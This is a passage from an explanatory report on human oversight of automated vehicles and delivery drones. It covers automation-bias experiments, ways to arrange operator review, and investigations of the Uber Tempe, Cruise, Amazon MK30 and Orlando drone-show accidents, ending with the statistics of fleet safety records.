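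Pilots relied less on the alarm when they expected it to miss problems. They looked at the gauges soon after every alarm, in about 4 seconds, but they also checked them more often when no alarm had sounded. This left less attention for the ground, and they tended to find fewer objects there. Two earlier drone experiments by Dixon and Wickens had found a similar pattern in performance, and the 2005 study added eye tracking to see where the pilots' attention went.

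The separation is not perfect, because the group with mostly false alarms also looked at the gauges twice as often as the group with the perfect alarm, although almost every failure triggered an alarm. Operators who distrusted the alarms had apparently also come to distrust the absence of an alarm. The groups had only about ten people each, and the difference in objects found was not statistically conclusive, so the direction of these effects matters more than the exact percentages.

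Wickens and colleagues estimated that such automation stops being useful when its reliability falls below roughly 70%. That figure suits their task, in which failures were common, but not tasks that involve searching for something rare.

### What 2% false alarms mean for a search team

Take a drone that photographs a hillside for lost hikers. Its software divides the pictures into 10,000 tiles, ten of which contain a person. A perception model flags 95% of the tiles with a person and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

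correct flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false flags: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

total: about 209 flags, of which 4.5% are correct

The model classifies 98% of the tiles correctly, but more than 95% of its flags are wrong. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each flag needs 70 minutes to check them all. If the flags come in random order, a flagged tile that contains a person waits an average of 35 minutes for review.

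The model is still very useful, because checking all 10,000 tiles at the same pace would take almost 56 hours. But the reviewer sees about 21 empty tiles for each one with a person, and a person in a dark jacket may look like the rocks in the previous 20 tiles. If the reviewer recognises 90% of the people in flagged tiles, the team finds on average 8.6 of the ten people instead of 9.5. If the model's misses are independent, there is a 40% chance that it missed at least one person.

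If a higher threshold reduced false alarms to 0.5% and detection to 85%, there would be about 58 flags and 20 minutes of work, but the model would miss 1.5 people on average instead of 0.5. Adding a second reviewer would halve the original 70 minutes without missing more people. The team could also review the highest-scoring flags first, which helps if the scores are informative. These choices depend on how long a hiker can survive on the hillside, so the model's developer cannot make them alone.

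### When people accept wrong advice

A reviewer is useful mainly for disagreeing with the model when it is wrong. Baker, Hinton and colleagues tested this in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) with 17 people who wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a dark landscape from a simulated drone. When an object appeared, participants had 2.5 seconds to decide whether it was a target. A coloured marker showed the AI's answer. The researchers told participants that the AI was imperfect and asked them to make their own judgement.

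One AI answered at once and was right 78% of the time, while the other took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

| AI | Human accuracy when the AI was right | Human accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, 78% reliable | 87.1% | 50.2% |
| Slow, 90% reliable | 90.3% | 61.1% |

The participants' overall accuracy, weighted by how often each AI was right, was about 79% with the fast AI and 87% with the slow one. The AIs alone would have scored 78% and 90%. Human review therefore raised accuracy by one percentage point with the fast AI and lowered it by about three with the slow one, because people rejected some good advice as well as accepting bad advice.

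Baker and colleagues conclude that people comply blindly with instant advice, while a delay lets them form their own view first. This is plausible, but the slow AI was also more accurate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of delay from that of accuracy. The paper also describes its conditions inconsistently, as poor visibility throughout in one place and as alternating easy and hard blocks in another.

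Adding more reviewers did not always solve the problem. The researchers simulated groups by combining different people's recorded answers, giving faster responses more weight. When the slow AI was wrong, groups of eight were always right, although it was wrong in only about 15 trials (10% of 150). With the fast AI, groups of eight were right only 74% of the time, because the same false marker had misled many of their members and the errors did not cancel out.

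The Houston Herald describes an experiment in which participants' first choices were correct about 70% of the time, but their accuracy fell to about 50% after they received unreliable AI advice. Participants who changed their minds to agree with the AI were no more confident afterwards.

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which did not involve vehicles, people who had high trust in an AI assistant were more likely to accept its wrong advice, and people who had low trust were more likely to reject its correct advice. An operator therefore gains little from training staff to be more suspicious in general, because staff need to be suspicious of particular answers.

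### Explanations and confidence scores

Developers often try to show why a model reached its answer. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested this with 131 students, who each had to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for 200 missions. A program recommended one and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions it showed its calculation in detail, including which weather and terrain factors it had considered, and in the other half it showed much less.

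With the detailed explanation, people accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported a lower workload. But they rejected wrong advice no more often than before, even though an attentive reader could see in the display that the program had left out a factor or miscalculated it. The explanations improved the participants' average performance by making them more willing to agree with the program.

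About half the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had taught them that these meant 90% and 60%. Seeing the confidence level had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although the students did use it. When the program was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

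One likely reason is that advice with a 60% chance of being right is still worth following if there is no better way to choose. The paper contrasts its null result with an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice on icing. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%, so pilots would have been right in 75% of low-confidence cases by doing the opposite of what was recommended. A confidence display can help people only if low values indicate that an answer is probably wrong, or if they prompt a check that people can carry out.

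Results from other fields are also mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that confidence levels helped people follow an AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low AI confidence reduced trust and agreement and made diagnosis slower. The extra time may be acceptable for a scan, but a drone above a garden has a limited battery.

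Letting people choose how much explanation they see has not helped so far. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in two studies with a similar vehicle task in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025). Participants asked for the fuller explanation on 41% of missions, and did so more often when a mission seemed difficult but not when the stakes were higher. Neither having the choice nor always seeing the fuller explanation improved accuracy, although always seeing it made decisions faster. When the researchers pooled all their work with this task, fuller explanations improved accuracy, so the benefit is probably real but too small or too variable to appear in every study.

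Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, studied how people review an AI's decisions after the event. Their 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, audited 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The researchers chose 14 alerts that the system had judged correctly and six that it had judged wrongly. One group saw only the system's verdict, another also had a dashboard of charts, and the third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence as the dashboard.

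| Group | Final accuracy | Kept a correct first judgement when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 74% | 29% |
| Chatbot | 71% | 11% |

Someone who agreed with every verdict would have scored 70%. The group without explanations did worse than that, and the group with the chatbot barely did better. Participants found the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard, but almost always gave up a correct judgement when the system disagreed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without checking the data.

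Participants had recorded a first judgement before using the explanations. Many designers recommend this as protection against automation bias, but it did not protect participants here. The last column rests on few cases, because each person saw only six wrong verdicts and the column counts only those that the person had first judged correctly. Still, the result is a problem for the EU AI Act's requirement that people be able to guard against trusting a system too readily, since an explanation meant to help with this may instead increase their trust in wrong verdicts.

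### Four ways to arrange a review

An operator can approve each action, veto it within a time limit, intervene when an alarm sounds, or review a sample afterwards. In an earlier example, one person was responsible for 20 parcel drones that each made three deliveries an hour. Here we assume that each check takes 20 seconds. For the alarm design, we also assume that all the drones are in the air and that there are nine false alarms per flight hour, as in the earlier example of a monitor that required three alarms in a row.

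| Design | If the person does nothing | Time needed per hour | Errors the person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each delivery | The drone keeps the parcel | 60 checks, or 20 minutes | Those visible before release |
| Veto within 30 seconds | The drone releases the parcel | 60 checks, or 20 minutes | Those visible before release, if the person looks in time |
| Intervene on alarm | The drone carries on | 180 false alarms, or 60 minutes | Those that the monitor detects |
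| Review 5% afterwards | The delivery is already over | 3 checks, or 1 minute | Only later errors of the same kind |

Approval and veto take the same amount of work, but queues affect them differently. If two drones arrive together under approval, the second uses some of its battery while it waits 20 seconds for the operator to check the first. Under a veto, the second drone's 30-second countdown runs during that wait, leaving the operator ten seconds for a check that takes 20. The parcel then goes down before the check is finished, unless the operator rejects it unseen.

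Cummings and Mitchell's results favour the veto on workload, since waiting reduced capacity least with the automatic display and its 30-second veto. But they compared waiting times, which do not measure how often a participant would have stopped a wrong strike. Under approval, an operator who approves 60 deliveries an hour, nearly all harmless, may start pressing the button out of habit. The log would then record decisions that the operator had not really made.

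Alarms save work only if they are rare and usually right. In the example, false alarms alone take up the whole hour, which leaves no time for real ones.

Reviewers who check a sample afterwards can judge each picture before seeing the model's answer. If they check 300 randomly chosen deliveries and find no errors, the true error rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence, provided they would have recognised every error. If they would recognise only half of the errors, the limit doubles to about 2%. The operator therefore also has to test the reviewers, for instance by mixing in pictures with known answers.

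Developers can combine these designs based on what the vehicle can do while it waits. A drone that can hover should wait for approval when its sensors disagree, because the delay does little harm and such cases are rare. When the remaining time is shorter than a person's measured response time, the drone needs an automatic stop.

### From volunteers to professional operators

People failed in these experiments under conditions that were in some ways harder and in other ways easier than those in a working control room. The students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* saw 50 wrong recommendations in under two hours. If a perception model wrongly reports that a landing pad is clear once in 100 flight hours, an operator with 20 drones in the air would see that error about once every five hours. Real operators get far less practice at catching errors and have more reason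 to expect none, so they may well miss a larger share.

On the other hand, professionals train for longer than the volunteers did, know the vehicles and face consequences for mistakes, while the volunteers' mistakes could not hurt anyone. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies with soldiers, ship navigators and nuclear plant operators that also generally found benefits from better explanations. These studies suggest that better explanations would help drone operators too, but not by how much.

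Researchers also learn little about boredom from short sessions. In the trials by Wang and colleagues, hazards began after about ten seconds, when anyone would still be alert. Laboratory research on vigilance has often used a single repetitive task, but Wohleber (2019) notes in *Vigilance and Automation* that people who operate several drones have to switch between different tasks with help from automation. Switching might keep them alert or tire them faster. A company that wants to rely on human review at the end of an eight-hour shift has to test it then, with its own staff and displays and with faults that the staff do not expect.

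## Accident investigations

In an accident, an unexpected fault tests the model, the limits around it and the person monitoring the vehicle together. Investigators can spend months examining a few seconds of operation. They must establish what the vehicle's software output, what the log preserved, which limit took effect, what a person could have done and what the company changed afterwards.

How much to trust an investigation's findings depends on who publishes them and when. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, publishes early facts that it may revise, and usually determines a "probable cause" at the end. It does not assign blame. A company that commissions its own investigation chooses the investigators and has some control over what the public sees.

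### A pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The system reported no sensor failures, and it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the recorded data to reconstruct what happened between the detection and the impact.

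| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
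| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Each time the label changed, the software discarded those positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but her label changed too often for the software to collect the positions it needed to calculate that.

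The software mislabeled the pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it also erased the record of her earlier positions. If it had kept those positions, it could have predicted the collision even while calling her a bicycle throughout. A test that scored each label separately would have counted several errors but missed the erased positions. According to the NTSB, Uber's design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

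### One second without braking

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which, to avoid a collision, the car would have to brake harder than 7 m/s² or increase its braking faster than 5 m/s² each second. In such cases, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the driver took over. It gave the driver no warning during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently.

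After the one second had passed, the software could brake as hard as its limits allowed if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as possible just to make a collision less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from her when the delay began, moving at 19.3 metres a second. Police found that it could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road, which gives a stopping distance of:

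19.3² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

Full braking at that moment might just have stopped the car in time. If the brakes had needed a quarter of a second to respond, the car would have hit her at roughly 17 miles an hour, but under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase, it would have hit her at about 35. Removing Uber's delay while keeping its other limits would have made little difference.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a favorable result,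 and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. Even so, the NTSB concluded that switching off the Volvo system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

### The safety driver's gaze

A camera facing the driver showed that, for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest glance there lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

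She told investigators she had been using a tablet that displayed the route and let her flag unusual events. Its log showed she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. Without the log and the camera, investigators would have had much less evidence to test her account.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

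The conditions of the job are relevant to this finding. The driver had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and laboratory studies of vigilance give little reason to expect constant attention after so many uneventful trips. Uber had also cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash (Fortune, 2019). A second crew member, or a reviewer watching footage from earlier trips, might have noticed the driver using a phone.

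After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to brake up to its maximum allowed level even when it could not prevent a collision. It also made the Volvo's own safety systems available during automated driving. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This claim is a useful check of the repair, but it is weaker evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because developers who know exactly how a crash happened can adjust their software to pass a replay of it.

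The NTSB also recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, require companies testing such systems on public roads to submit safety self-assessments. NHTSA (2020) replied formally the following March.

### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then moved off again and, according to Electrek (2024), dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

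Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that Exponent found the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the other car hit her. Carrier Management (2024) lists three of the later failures that led to the dragging: the taxi failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and had its own position wrong.

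Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*, a repost without a named author, quotes Exponent on how these errors led to the taxi's movement after the crash. The software classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. This agrees with Carrier Management's account.

Pulling over is a fallback manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. It is sensible after another car scrapes the taxi's door, but extremely dangerous when a person is under the taxi. The decision to pull over also depended on the perception software that had just failed.

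A simpler rule would be for the vehicle to stop after any detected collision and stay still until a person has checked around it. The vehicle wouldn't need to work out which side was hit. This rule would have prevented the dragging, but it would leave some cars blocking traffic or stuck in dangerous places, so the designer would need to add exceptions.

Nobody was in the taxi to intervene. A car at walking pace covers 20 feet in a little over 4 seconds, so a remote operator who had to notice the alert, find the right camera and understand the picture would probably have been too late.

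### What regulators saw

Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. According to Cruise, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Electrek reported that the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated Cruise's conduct for the company, said Cruise had tried to send regulators the full video but "internet connectivity issues" had prevented them from receiving all of it.

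The quality of the connection does not settle the dispute, because Cruise's staff could have told the regulators in one sentence that the taxi had dragged the woman. Davina News quotes Quinn Emanuel as calling it a "fundamentally flawed approach" to assume that a video relieves a company of explaining the relevant facts. Better logging would not have solved the problem, because the recording had survived and the people who understood it still had to tell others what it contained.

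Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. In a November 2024 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

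Quinn Emanuel's report became public in January 2024. A judge at California's utilities regulator had also directed Cruise to attach a copy to its settlement motion (Cruise, 2024). The report includes Exponent's analysis, but Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the published version of that analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The findings may still be right, and several embarrass the company that paid for them, which counts in their favour. However, outside engineers cannot repeat the analysis from the published text, whereas they can repeat parts of the NTSB's work on Tempe.

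### Drones that switched off in the air

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed four minutes apart at its test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, reports that one drone cut power to all six propellers 217 feet above the ground as it returned to land, and the other did the same at 183 feet. Lidar readings had led the software to register a landing that had not happened.

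RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the probable cause for one of the aircraft was an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. No published account attributes the false reading to a learned model, so the case is evidence about the limits of perception software in general.

The role of rain is less certain. Bloomberg, which had reviewed NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the lidar more susceptible to it. DroneDJ (2025), following that report, says the update had increased the sensor's sensitivity. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Both accounts might be accurate, since a weather station can miss a light shower over a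 nearby test pad. The NTSB's probable cause does not mention rain.

Another disagreement concerns Amazon's removal of two landing switches from the MK30. On the previous model, these switches were on the underside and closed when the drone touched the ground. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software confirmed a landing only if two of three sensors agreed: the lidar and the two switches. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the motors, because both switches would have stayed open.

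Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that using one system instead of another would have prevented a past accident. It also said it had found other ways to replicate the switches' function. Bloomberg's explanation of the voting rule is fairly convincing, but it comes from anonymous sources, and switches can fail too. A developer could also have added a check, without a new sensor, that rejects a reading that the drone is on the ground if it was 217 feet up a moment earlier.

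Nobody could have intervened after the motors stopped, because an object dropped from 217 feet lands in about 3.7 seconds. Someone who understood the cause within four minutes could have told the other drone not to land, but neither crash report suggests that anyone did, and four minutes is very little time to diagnose a new software fault.

Amazon suspended commercial drone flights in January 2025 and said the main reason was dust in Arizona that could disturb the altitude readings. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system on 12 March. Amazon said the drones now used several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident, but declined to describe the design. Flights resumed in April.

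### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025) reproduces the NTSB's account, from which it is possible to put together this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
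| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47:24 | One drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its recorded track ends about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | Another drone departs |
| 09:58:04 | It starts to descend from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends about 160 feet east of the crane, at a height of about 60 feet |

Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane raised just after the morning scan could be missing from the obstacle map for four or five hours. The drones' planned height was about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that his boom reached 197 feet.

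The seven minutes between the loss of one drone's track and the departure of the next matter as much as the scan. A simple rule could have stopped all departures on a route when a drone on it disappeared without explanation, even if nobody had yet identified the crane or any other cause. The NTSB has not published who at Amazon knew about the first collision when the second drone left.

Shepardson's (2025) *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* reports that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries for a day. Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, a news summary, says the company found no fault in its system and added visual inspections for moving obstructions. According to FLYING, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two collisions with one obstacle seemed to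 indicate a systemic problem. Amazon and the association could both be right if every component worked as intended but the design relied on a scan that was too infrequent for a working construction site.

### Where the published record ends

Investigators have not publicly explained why neither drone avoided the crane in Tolleson. Copies on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site, list the status of both cases as "Factual report" and give no probable cause.

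According to FLYING, the MK30 should start a precautionary landing when it encounters an obstacle. Investigators downloaded the flight data after the accident, but the published account contains only times, heights and positions, not what the perception system detected. The drones may have failed to detect the crane, detected it too late, or detected it and not responded, and each fault would require a different repair.

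One drone's track data ended at about 200 feet, but the crane operator estimated that the drones hit the boom at 150 to 165 feet. At the MK30's typical speed of about 67 miles an hour, the drone would have covered the last 150 feet in about 1.5 seconds. It may have started to descend in that time, or the operator's estimate may be wrong.

The other drone's record shows that it descended 145 feet in 4 seconds. A free fall from that height takes about 3 seconds, so the data fits a damaged drone falling after it hit the boom. It also fits a drone that began to descend before the collision, perhaps to avoid it. FLYING notes that it is unclear which happened first. NTSB Reports gives the same times to the nearest second, and a record of the motor commands at shorter intervals would probably show the order.

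A closed investigation can have the same gap. During a test in Pendleton on 21 February 2025, Amazon staff put a cart in an MK30's delivery area and flew another drone above it to see how the MK30 would respond. The MK30 detected the drone overhead, descended away from it and hit the cart. It stopped on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, started to oscillate and crashed.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control, but does not explain why the drone failed to keep clear. The investigators did not travel to the scene, and the report does not record whether the software had detected the cart. Amazon would need to change how the drone chooses between two hazards if the software had detected the cart, or how it detects objects below if it had not. The NTSB also lists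 "Aircraft control - Pilot" among its findings, a category from which an engineer can learn little about a drone that was responding automatically.

The Tempe record is very detailed but has a small gap. Because of a communication delay between parts of the system, investigators could not tell whether the car had started its planned slowdown before the driver took the wheel. An earlier start would hardly have changed the outcome, since she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. In a case with half a second left before impact, the same delay could prevent investigators from telling whether a safeguard had worked.

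### A geofence in the wrong place

In 2024, a drone in a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The NTSB's final report, published on 15 September 2026 and summarised in FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), concerns a failure of containment. The drones were flying a planned display, and nothing in the summary suggests that a learned model caused the accident.

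When the show began, its flight area was 59 feet out of place and closer to the spectators than planned. The pilot had not updated the geofence, which left a smaller safety buffer than the company's standards required. According to flight data, the drone reached 66 miles an hour before it crossed the geofence and was still travelling at about 45 when it hit the boy. At 66 miles an hour, a drone covers 59 feet in about 0.6 seconds, so the misplaced flight area left a safeguard that much less time to act.

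The pilot lost control of 43 drones but continued the show. He told investigators that intervening could have created additional hazards. The worry was reasonable with so many drones in the air, but it means the stop button was not a dependable limit once the show had started. He also said that another five or ten minutes with his checklist would have made the difference.

Sky Elements, the company that ran the show, agreed with the findings. It now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, independent checks of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight parameters. An independent check could have caught the misplaced area before takeoff, when there was plenty of time to correct it.

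### The cases side by side

| Case and status | Software output | Record | Limit | What a person could do | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018: NTSB cause determined | Changing labels and wrong predicted paths | Detailed sensor, tablet and driver-camera data | Braking delayed; Volvo's brakes off | Attentive driver probably had time | Tracks kept; stronger emergency braking |
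| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023: company-commissioned findings | Frontal collision misread as side impact | Video and vehicle data; public analysis redacted | Pull-over chosen instead of emergency stop | Very little during the dragging | Software update; operations later ended |
| Amazon, Pendleton, December 2024: NTSB cause determined | False landing | Enough to identify the altitude error | Nothing blocked the motor shutdown | Nothing after shutdown; four minutes to warn the other drone | Several altitude inputs |
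| Amazon, Pendleton, February 2025: NTSB cause determined | Drone overhead detected; cart unknown | Published report relies largely on Amazon's account | Avoidance manoeuvre led into the cart | Unclear | Not published |
| Amazon, Tolleson, October 2025: factual report, no published cause | Unknown | Track published, but no perception output | Twice-daily scan preceded the crane | Seven minutes to stop the next departure | More visual inspections, according to a news summary |
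| Sky Elements, Orlando, 2024: NTSB cause determined | No learned model identified | Flight path, speed and settings | Flight area and geofence wrongly set | Check before take-off | Second pilot and independent checks |

The investigation of a more recent Amazon crash is at a much earlier stage. Betz's *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (2026) reports that an MK30 hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit in November 2026. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) says the FAA and the NTSB are both investigating. The drone may have failed to detect a thin cable, but a motor fault or a position error could also have brought it into the wires.

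### What one accident can prove

Case reports are especially good at showing how safeguards depend on one another. In Tempe, Uber could accept a delay before braking because it expected the driver to act, but the driver had become used to a car that nearly always handled the road. The Volvo's automatic emergency braking might have compensated for both weaknesses, but it was switched off. An engineer who tested the software, the driver and the emergency braking separately could have judged each weakness tolerable because another safeguard was supposed to compensate for it.

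The same report is not enough to judge whether the one-second delay was a bad idea overall. Uber introduced it to prevent needless hard braking, which has its own dangers. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's automated test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Nobody has published how many emergency stops the delay prevented, or how many of those stops would have caused a rear-end collision. The investigation shows that the delay could contribute to a death, but a designer choosing the length of such a delay would also need those numbers.

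Those 37 events gave little warning of what happened to Herzberg. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. A company that corrected only the causes of these events could still have had software that lost track of a pedestrian each time it changed her label.

Safeguards that work also produce few investigation reports. In Waco, Texas, in November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden, then made what the company calls a "safe contingent landing", injuring nobody. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB classed the strike as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, according to FLYING. There is therefore no NTSB report on how the landing software found a clear place to land or how close it came to choosing a bad one. Investigators would probably have examined that software in detail if it had failed and the drone had hit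 someone.

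## Fleet records and the safety case

Investigators rarely examine safe landings, but an operator can count them in its fleet records. The operator can then calculate a failure rate, which a single accident cannot provide, by dividing the number of failures by the number of flights, hours or miles in which they could have happened.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every flight has the same chance p of a failure, whatever happened on the others. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

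(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 deliveries without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 333. To show a rate below one failure per million flight hours, an operator needs about three million hours without a failure. A hundred drones, each flying eight hours a day, would take about ten years to log those hours. If one failure occurs, the operator needs about 4.7 million hours in total.

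Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for cars in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016). They found that a driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched the American fatality rate of the time.

The formula assumes that flights are independent and conditions don't change. Ten thousand deliveries to the same 50 gardens provide little evidence about how the drones handle trampolines if none of those gardens has one.

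### The flights in the BEYOND programme

The FAA started the BEYOND program in October 2020 to test advanced drone operations with state, local and tribal governments. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026) reports more than 70,000 flights in the first phase, including more than 48,000 beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* gives the exact BVLOS figure as 48,383.

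If none of those flights injured anyone on the ground, the injury rate is below 3/48,383, or about one in 16,000 flights, at 95% confidence. The department's announcement contains no incident counts, so this limit applies only to kinds of event that never happened on those flights. If the flights averaged 15 minutes, they total about 12,000 hours, less than half the hours an operator would need to demonstrate SORA's containment rate of 1 in 10,000 hours from flight hours alone.

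Most of these flights also had a visual observer, a person who watches the sky for other aircraft. Operators flew fewer than 763 without one, and a company that wants to deliver parcels without observers can rely only on those flights as evidence. Even 763 flights without a failure would only put an upper limit of about one in 250 on the failure rate.

*FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports from the same audit that two participants flew 95% of the BVLOS flights. Other FAA partnership programmes logged 85,753 flights, all with an observer. Adding those flights would tighten the limit for operations with an observer but would not improve the evidence for operations without one.

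Even the figure of 763 is uncertain. The FAA had recorded one operator's BVLOS flights as having an observer, but the operator told the auditors that the flights had none, according to Unmanned Airspace. The auditors recommended a single searchable database for all BVLOS flights and a better way to validate the data, and the FAA agreed.

*GAO report*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, suggests that the number of safe operations worldwide may answer concerns about flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Before relying on such a number, a regulator would need to know which events the operators counted as failures and who checked the count.

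### Aircraft that a drone cannot hear

Most flights never test a drone's collision-avoidance system, so even an accurate count of flights can mislead readers about the risk of a mid-air collision. If a drone meets a crewed aircraft on one flight in 1,000, then 48,383 flights include about 48 encounters. Avoiding a collision in all 48 shows only that the system fails in fewer than about 6% of encounters.

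The encounters in a record may also be the easy ones. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), from the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the FAA had approved over 1,000 BVLOS waivers by December 2025. Most rely on ADS-B In, a receiver for the position signals that other aircraft broadcast. Gliders and balloons without electrical systems cannot broadcast, and the rules exempt some crop dusters and helicopters that stay low and outside controlled airspace. Some military and law enforcement flights may switch the signal off, and hills can block it.

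General aviation groups told GAO that drones should carry a second means of detection, such as a camera or microphones, or use radar on the ground. Extra onboard equipment makes a drone heavier, so it hits harder if it falls. The developer has to balance a lower risk of collision against a higher risk to people below.

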